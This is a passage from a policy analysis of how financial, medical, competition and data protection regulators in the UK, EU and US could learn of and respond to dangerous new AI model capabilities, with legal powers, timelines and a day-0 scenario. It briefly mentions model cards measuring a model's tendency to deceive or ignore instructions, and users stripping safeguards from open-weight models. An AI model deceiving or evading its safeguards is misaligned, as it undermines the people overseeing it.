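In the United States, the Commerce Department's CAISI also tests models under voluntary agreements. The first two, which its predecessor signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, provide access to major new models before and after release. It is a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, so CAISI's staff would probably want the developer's consent or clear legal grounds before sending unpublished results to the Federal Reserve or the FDA.

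The simplest way to share test results with regulators would be to agree on the terms before testing begins. The agreement between an institute and a developer could name the regulators that may receive a short confidential notice when a model passes an agreed threshold. The notice would state what the model can do, how the institute tested it and when the public will get access. It could leave out how the model works and the exact test prompts. A bank supervisor could act on such a notice, and a rival developer would learn little from it if it leaked.

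### The EU's AI Office

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require developers of general-purpose models to provide the documents the Act makes them keep and any other information needed to check their compliance. The Commission acts mainly through its AI Office.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to check compliance. The Office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate systemic risks, which are risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. Since August 2026, a developer that refuses access has risked a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

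A national regulator can ask for these powers to be used if it is a market surveillance authority, which checks that AI systems comply with the Act. Financial supervisors will normally have this role for banks' high-risk systems. Suppose a bank uses a general-purpose model to decide who gets a loan, and the developer will not tell the supervisor how it tested the model. If the supervisor cannot complete its investigation without this information, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it under Article 75. The AI Office must supply whatever it considers relevant within 30 days. Under Article 88, the supervisor can also ask the Commission to use its other powers, including evaluating the model, if the supervisor needs this for its work under the Act.

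Article 77 lets authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain documents about certain high-risk systems. If the documents are not enough, these authorities can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test.

These links were designed for investigating a particular high-risk system, so they are of little use for discovering a new ability. A chatbot that becomes excellent at pension advice, for example, may not be a high-risk system. The links will also have little effect until the rules on high-risk systems begin to apply in December 2027. Until then, the AI Office can warn national supervisors informally, but it must protect developers' confidential information.

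The Act also requires the EU to identify the most capable models. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore learn of a large model during training, earlier than through almost any other official channel.

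But the amount of computing is a poor guide to what a model will be able to do, especially once people give it new tools. The Commission can consider other evidence, such as test results, the tools the model can use, its level of autonomy and how many businesses use it.

This definition compares models only with one another. A sector regulator would do better to compare them with people or with existing safeguards. For example, a financial regulator could ask to be notified when a model gives better pension advice than most qualified advisers, or when bank staff can no longer tell its imitation of a customer's voice from the real one. A model could cross either threshold without being among the world's most advanced.

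### What developers publish

Developers describe their own tests in system cards, which some of them call model cards. The card for a major model typically covers the model's ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, its tendency to deceive or ignore instructions, and how well its safeguards work. The card often includes results from outside testers as well, so for many new models it is the best single public document.

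Developers usually publish model cards on the day of release, but some cards have come later. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card in August. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish a report by the time they release a new or substantially modified model. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments.

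Even a card published on time may come after the first customers have started using the model. Some of Anthropic's partners had used Claude Mythos for several weeks before the company announced it. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice send the AI Office a report on each of their most capable models, normally by the time the model goes on the market. These reports contain more detail than the public gets, but national bank and medical regulators do not automatically receive them.

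System cards are much more useful to some regulators than to others. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 included results from HealthBench, in which the company scores a model's responses in 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by doctors. A medical regulator can compare these results across models, although good answers to written questions do not show how patients will act on them. A competition authority is unlikely to learn from a card whether pricing agents keep prices high, and a data protection authority will seldom find a measured rate of re-identification.

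Sector regulators could ask developers to add a page of results for them. The FCA, for example, could provide 50 pension questions and marking instructions, and developers could report the scores for each new version. The FCA should keep a second set private to check whether developers had trained their models on the first.

A developer also chooses which results to publish and how to describe them. By Anthropic's count, Mythos had found 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software by 22 May. A candidate flaw may be a false alarm, and Anthropic had reported only 1,596, or 7 per cent, to the software's maintainers. In its July report, the Bank wrote that Anthropic "had identified" the 23,019 candidate flaws. A few days later, Bailey wrote more cautiously to the Treasury Committee's chair that Anthropic "claimed to have identified" them. AISI's tests are especially valuable because they let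 the Bank support its conclusions without relying on the developer's figures.

### Testing before release

Bailey has argued that governments need to agree on how to test and release advanced models. He also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), and wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors in August. The National (2026) quotes his warning that many countries lack procedures for controlling how developers build and release these models. According to the FSB's (2026) summary, the letter calls on authorities to support safe and responsible release around the world.

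Bailey wrote in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail* that the Bank had called for stronger international coordination on testing models "before wider deployment", because no country can seal itself off from the risks.

The case for testing models before release is strong. A bank needs time to repair its software, and it gets that time only if somebody tests the model and warns the bank before attackers can use it. A test after release may be just as accurate, but criminals can already run the model by then. A bank supervisor cannot arrange earlier testing alone, because the developer may be in another country and have no duty to answer the supervisor's requests.

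However, an agreement on testing might not help every regulator, because governments might require tests only for catastrophic risks. Testers may also miss an ability that somebody discovers months later. The FSB cannot force its members to adopt common rules, and developers would object to long delays if competitors in other countries could release their models sooner.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to control in this way. Their developers may not cooperate with testers before release, and nobody can withdraw a model once people have copied it. Users can often remove its safeguards easily. Institutes can test a downloaded model without asking permission, as CAISI did with models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025, but only after the model's public release.

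A supervisor can still get some warning of what open-weight models may soon be able to do by watching closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. The Bank cites evidence that open-weight models may be only 4 to 8 months behind the best closed ones. AISI had earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber ability for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. When it later tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, it found that the gap had narrowed.

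If the Bank's estimate is right, an ability that first appeared in a closed model in April 2026 would reach open-weight models between August and December. Keeping the closed model from the public would give banks those months to prepare. A supervisor that receives an institute's results can therefore use them to forecast what open-weight models will be able to do, and ask banks to finish their most urgent repairs before the earliest date anyone could download a model with the same ability.

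## What a regulator can do once it knows

A bank supervisor that expects criminals to gain a new ability within months can ask banks to speed up their repairs, but a request is one of its weakest options. Regulators can also order a bank to stop using a model, take a medical device off the market or forbid a developer from processing people's data. Most of the stronger measures require more evidence or a suspected breach of the law, and few bind the developer.

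The table lists the main responses in rough order of force, with one legal system as the example for each.

| Response | Legal basis | Evidence required | Time to take effect | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | General functions; no special power | Reasonable concern | Same day | Nobody |
| Changed examination | Powers to inspect and question supervised firms | None against a particular firm | Days to months | Deployer, which must answer |
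| Stress test (UK) | The Bank of England's financial stability role | A plausible scenario | More than a year until findings | Nobody, because it is voluntary |
| Condition on a firm's use (UK) | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 | That the condition is desirable to advance the regulator's objectives | Same day if necessary | Deployer |
| Recall (US) | Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, section 518(e) | Reasonable probability of serious harm or death | Sales stop at once; recall after the chance of a hearing | Device's maker and sellers |
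| Interim measures (EU) | Regulation 1/2003, Article 8 | Apparent infringement and risk of serious, irreparable damage to competition | Months | The suspected firm, possibly the developer |
| Ban on processing (EU) | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Apparent breach of data protection law | Same day | Controller or processor, including the developer |

### Warnings, examinations and the 2027 stress test

A regulator can issue a warning within hours, as officials did with Claude Mythos, but firms do not have to follow it. In November 2026 UK regulators published practices for banks that have less time to fix software flaws because of AI. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) notes that these are non-binding. If a bank ignores them, its supervisor may well ask why.

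Supervisors can change the questions they ask almost as quickly. Anand and colleagues reported in October that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. Such plans are useful even when the danger comes from a model the bank doesn't use. Anand and colleagues also describe a hack on South Korean banks. According to the security company CrowdStrike, the attacker probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code. Restricting the banks' own use of AI would not have stopped the attacker, but a good recovery plan could have limited the damage.

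The Bank of England's 2027 stress test will include advanced AI and examine how firms restore their services and how disruption affects financial stability, according to Business Quarter. Firms seem to accept the need for the test. In the latest survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88 per cent of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of advanced AI models to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years.

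The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the test's format. The Bank invites the most important firms in rotation, and they take part voluntarily. In the 2024 test, firms modelled the effects of a hypothetical disruption, supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. The current test, about the failure of a cloud provider, began in April 2026, and its findings will come out in summer 2027. If the next one follows the same timetable, its findings on AI will come out in summer 2028, too late to help with any particular model.

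A stress test can still lead to stricter requirements. After the 2022 test, the Bank revised its standard for how much disruption to payments it would tolerate. Bailey has written that the Bank is considering whether to expect stronger recovery options for critical services, such as rebuilding systems from scratch in an isolated environment or having a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service. The Bank also lets organisations it doesn't regulate join its tests as observers and advisers, so it could invite a model's developer, which may know better than any bank what an attacker could do with the next version.

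### Conditions on how banks use a model

UK financial regulators can restrict a bank's use of AI without showing that the bank has broken a rule. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) can impose a new requirement on a bank if it thinks this is desirable to advance any of its objectives. The requirement can take effect immediately if the PRA reasonably considers that necessary. The PRA could therefore order a bank to stop letting an AI assistant approve payments, with effect from the same day. The bank could challenge the decision in a tribunal.

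The FCA has a similar power. It can also make temporary rules about financial products, lasting up to 12 months, without the usual consultation, which would be quicker than writing to hundreds of firms. These measures bind the licensed firms that deploy a model, but the developer could still offer it to everyone else.

The regulators have stronger powers over designated suppliers. The Treasury added five companies on 17 November, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). OpenAI and Anthropic are not among them. Under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, a regulator can direct a designated supplier to do or not do anything it specifies, immediately if necessary. If a designated cloud company hosted a dangerous new version of a model as part of a service the regulators oversee, they might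 order the company to stop supplying that version to banks. A supplier that obeys a direction meant to reduce a threat to financial stability is generally immune from claims for damages, so it would have little reason to delay.

The regulators can also prohibit financial firms from using a designated supplier, but only if they consider that the supplier has broken the regime's requirements and are satisfied that the ban will not threaten financial stability. This makes a ban hardest to justify for the suppliers on which banks depend most. The procedure also takes about six weeks, because those affected get at least 14 days to respond to a warning notice and then normally have 28 days to go to a tribunal before the ban can take effect.

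US bank regulators can issue a temporary cease-and-desist order that takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. But they have to show a violation or an unsafe practice that is likely to do serious damage, for instance by making the bank insolvent or weakening its condition before the full proceedings end. A newly discovered AI capability that has harmed nobody would rarely meet that test.

### Recalls and unapproved devices

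If the FDA finds a reasonable probability that a medical device would cause serious harm or death, it can order the maker and sellers to stop distributing it immediately and to tell hospitals and doctors to stop using it. The companies can have a hearing within 10 days, after which the FDA may order a recall. A software recall can mean correcting the product, for example by returning to an earlier version of the model. The FDA seldom needs to use this power because makers usually recall dangerous devices voluntarily.

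By law, the FDA cannot order the recall of a device from hospitals if it decides that removing the device would put patients at greater risk than leaving it in use. For example, if a hospital relies on an AI tool to find strokes at night, its patients might be safer with a somewhat less reliable tool than with none.

A recall binds the model's developer only if that developer is also responsible for the device. If a company builds a diagnostic app on another company's model, the FDA can take the app off the market, but the model remains available to anyone with a browser.

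To act against a general-purpose chatbot, the FDA would first have to establish that the chatbot's intended use makes it a medical device. The agency would probably begin with a warning letter, which usually asks for a reply within 15 working days and doesn't bind the developer. The government would normally need a court order to force the developer to stop.

In July 2025 the FDA sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness bands, because it regarded a feature that estimated blood pressure as an unapproved medical device. Whoop disagreed and continued to offer the feature, and in January 2026 the FDA's revised wellness guidance took a more permissive view of such features. This dispute concerned one feature of a clearly described product, and a developer could argue for much longer about a chatbot that also writes poems and computer programs.

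### Interim measures in competition cases

Competition cases often take years, so the European Commission can order interim measures while it investigates. To do so, it must find an apparent infringement of competition law and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. In June 2019 it formally proposed measures against Broadcom, a chip maker it suspected of using exclusive deals to shut out rivals, and imposed them 112 days later. These were its first interim measures in 18 years.

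National authorities can be faster. In November 2025, Italy's competition authority opened interim proceedings over WhatsApp terms that would have excluded rival AI chatbots. About four weeks later, it ordered Meta, WhatsApp's owner, to suspend the terms. The UK's threshold for interim measures is lower than the EU's, since the CMA needs only to suspect an infringement and show an urgent need to prevent significant damage or protect the public interest.

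Broadcom and Meta had each adopted terms that an authority could order them to drop. If two shops' pricing agents keep prices high without communicating, an authority may have no infringement on which to base an order, even if it has measured exactly how much the latest model raises prices. Even if the agents have agreed prices by email, an order would mainly bind the shops.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

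Data protection authorities have the strongest power to act quickly against a developer. Italy's authority, the Garante, has used it against several AI companies, including OpenAI and DeepSeek.

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. It said that OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data and appeared to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train the model. It also objected to ChatGPT's inaccurate statements about people and to the lack of any check on users' ages.

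OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the next day and offered refunds to paying customers. In April the Garante set out the changes it wanted, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it. OpenAI had added clearer privacy information, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and a question about age.

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025, eight days after the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, it gave the company 20 days to say which data it collected, where it stored them and on what legal basis. DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it, and the Garante imposed a ban on 30 January. By then, the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

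The later case against OpenAI was much less successful. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that the Garante found OpenAI had used personal data to train ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had failed to be transparent. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The court also cancelled an order for OpenAI to run a media campaign about AI training (WSGR's *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026)).

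PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) explains that the court decided the Garante had no right to judge the case, and did not find OpenAI innocent. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no EU establishment when the Garante blocked ChatGPT, so each national authority could act on its own, but it opened an Irish base in February 2024, during the investigation.

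If the Garante wanted to block ChatGPT today, it would probably have to use the GDPR's urgency procedure. This lets an authority other than the lead one act in exceptional circumstances, but only in its own country and for up to three months. A longer ban across the EU would depend on Ireland's authority or a decision by the European Data Protection Board.

The bans on ChatGPT and DeepSeek both concerned personal data. The GDPR would not have let the Garante ban ChatGPT for becoming too good at finding software flaws. Since nearly every developer processes some personal data, an authority worried about such an ability could look for a privacy violation and ban the model on that ground. But a court might find the ban disproportionate to the violation. The developer could also end the ban by correcting the violation, as OpenAI did in 2023, when ChatGPT returned to Italy with the same abilities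 as before.

The position is different when the ability involves personal data. If a chatbot could name patients from anonymised records, an authority could reasonably argue that the developer's processing of the answers was unlawful. The authority could then keep the ban in place until the developer had dealt with the ability, at least in its own service.

### A dangerous ability on day 0

Suppose that on day 0 a developer with no EU establishment updates its model. The new version is extremely persuasive because it can infer people's fears from how they write. A bank's assistant starts talking customers into loans they cannot afford. A heart disease app built on the model persuades some patients to stop taking their medication. Shops' pricing agents, also running on the model, persuade rival shops' agents to raise prices.

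The table assumes that all the regulators see the same convincing test results on day 10. It also assumes that an urgent order takes two days to prepare, which is how long the Garante took to ban DeepSeek after sending it questions, and that the FDA needs two weeks to judge the medical risk. The other intervals come from the legal deadlines and cases above.

| Regulator and measure | Earliest day | Who must act |
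|---|---|---|
| PRA or FCA restricts the bank's assistant | 12 | The bank |
| EU data protection authority bans processing | 12 | The developer, in that country |
| UK Information Commissioner issues an urgent enforcement notice, with at least 24 hours to comply | 13 | The developer |
| FDA stops distribution of the heart app | 24 | The app's maker and sellers |
| FDA orders a recall after a hearing | 34 | The app's maker and sellers |
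| Competition authority orders interim measures, at Italy's pace | 40 | The shops |
| UK regulators ban financial firms from using a designated supplier that broke the rules | 54 | The supplier and its financial customers |
| European Commission orders interim measures, at the pace of the Broadcom case | 124 | The shops |

If the FDA sent the chatbot's developer a warning letter on day 24, the reply would be due around day 45, and the developer would still be free to continue. These estimates are optimistic because officials would probably disagree about whether the test results were convincing, and lawyers would want more than two days.

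For banks and personal data, slow detection would delay the first orders more than the legal procedure would. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. With the same lag, the first orders would come on day 85, and the procedure would account for only two of those days. Faster detection would help less in competition cases, because an authority that knew on day 0 could still need about four months to impose interim measures.

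The first binding order may also leave most people exposed. The bank's customers would be safe on day 12, but people who used the developer's own chatbot would be protected only where a data protection authority had acted. A criminal could keep using the model through a connection in another country.

A supervisor can sometimes do more by strengthening banks' defences than by restricting the model. If the new ability were voice imitation, the PRA could require banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. That would protect customers from every model with the ability, including those whose developers ignore regulators.

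### Acting too early or too late

Acting on a false alarm can disrupt services that people rely on. In June 2020 the FCA froze the UK business of Wirecard, a payments company, the day after its German parent filed for insolvency. The FCA wanted to protect customers' money, but several financial apps relied on Wirecard, and many of their users could not use their cards or accounts until the freeze was lifted a few days later. In its discussion of AI, UK Finance, the banking trade body, notes that shutting down a shared service as a precaution could disrupt several firms at once.

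The block on ChatGPT also had drawbacks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. People in Italy also used tools for bypassing internet blocks more. The recovery suggests that many users soon found another way to work, which reduced both the ban's harm and the protection it offered.

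Restricting access to a model may take it away from the people who defend banks against cyber attacks that use it. Bailey has written that many firms already use the latest models they can get to find flaws and respond to threats faster, although he also considers some restrictions on access important. When the US export controls led Anthropic to switch off Mythos 5 in June 2026, any customer using it to repair software lost access.

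A simple calculation can help a regulator decide. Let *p* be the probability that the dangerous ability is real, *L* the harm it would cause during the next week, *s* the share of that harm a restriction would prevent, and *C* the cost of the restriction. Acting immediately is worthwhile if:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

Suppose the ability would cause £20 million of fraud, and taking the model away from banks for a week would cost £2 million in delayed repairs. If the restriction would prevent all the fraud, the regulator should act when the probability that the ability is real is above 10 per cent. If criminals can get the same ability elsewhere and the restriction would prevent only a tenth of the fraud, the restriction isn't worthwhile even if the ability is certain to be real. Switching off one feature at a cost of £200,000 might prevent nearly as much fraud as removing the whole model, and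 would be justified at a probability of just over 1 per cent.

These figures are invented, and a real regulator would have to guess most of them. Still, they support acting early with a narrow restriction that expires after a week or two unless new tests justify extending it. Waiting for certainty makes sense only if the harm is small or reversible. If the model's weights are about to become public, a regulator that waits another month may no longer be able to limit access to the model.

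### Who decides

When several regulators have partial powers, each normally decides under its own law. In the persuasive chatbot case, the PRA could restrict the bank while the data protection authority did nothing, or the other way round. No UK sector regulator can decide for the whole economy that a model is too dangerous to use. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum helps four UK regulators work together but cannot give them orders.

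Finance has clearer rules. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA must coordinate their work on critical suppliers and consult one another before using their powers over them. Under section 3I of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, the PRA can direct the FCA not to take certain actions, for instance if they might threaten financial stability. So if the FCA wanted to protect consumers by stopping banks from using a model, the PRA could block the ban if it believed that payments would fail without the model.

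The chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked who leads on AI and cyber security in finance. Bailey called it "inherently a shared responsibility" between regulators, the government and national security authorities, though the Treasury is the lead government department for the sector's resilience. Sharing the work is sensible because the National Cyber Security Centre knows more about attackers and the PRA more about banks. But it does not settle who would decide whether to switch off a model that some banks needed for defence and others were using unsafely.

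EU law partly addresses cases where regulators' responsibilities overlap. In 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice held that a competition authority may consider whether a company complies with the GDPR. The authority must cooperate with the data protection authorities and cannot contradict a decision they have already made about the same conduct.

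The European Commission has the broadest power over the model itself. Article 93 of the AI Act lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where necessary and appropriate. Since August 2026, it has also been able to fine developers that refuse. The persuasive chatbot could be a suitable case, because harmful manipulation is one of the risks the EU's code of practice covers. National regulators would then need to send their evidence to the AI Office quickly, while using their own powers to protect customers and patients.

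The UK has no equivalent, so its regulators would have to agree in advance which of them takes the lead on each kind of capability. The Bank of England could follow its December exercise for financial authorities with one that includes the Information Commissioner and the MHRA. Together they could practise a case in which the regulator with the strongest evidence has no power over the developer.
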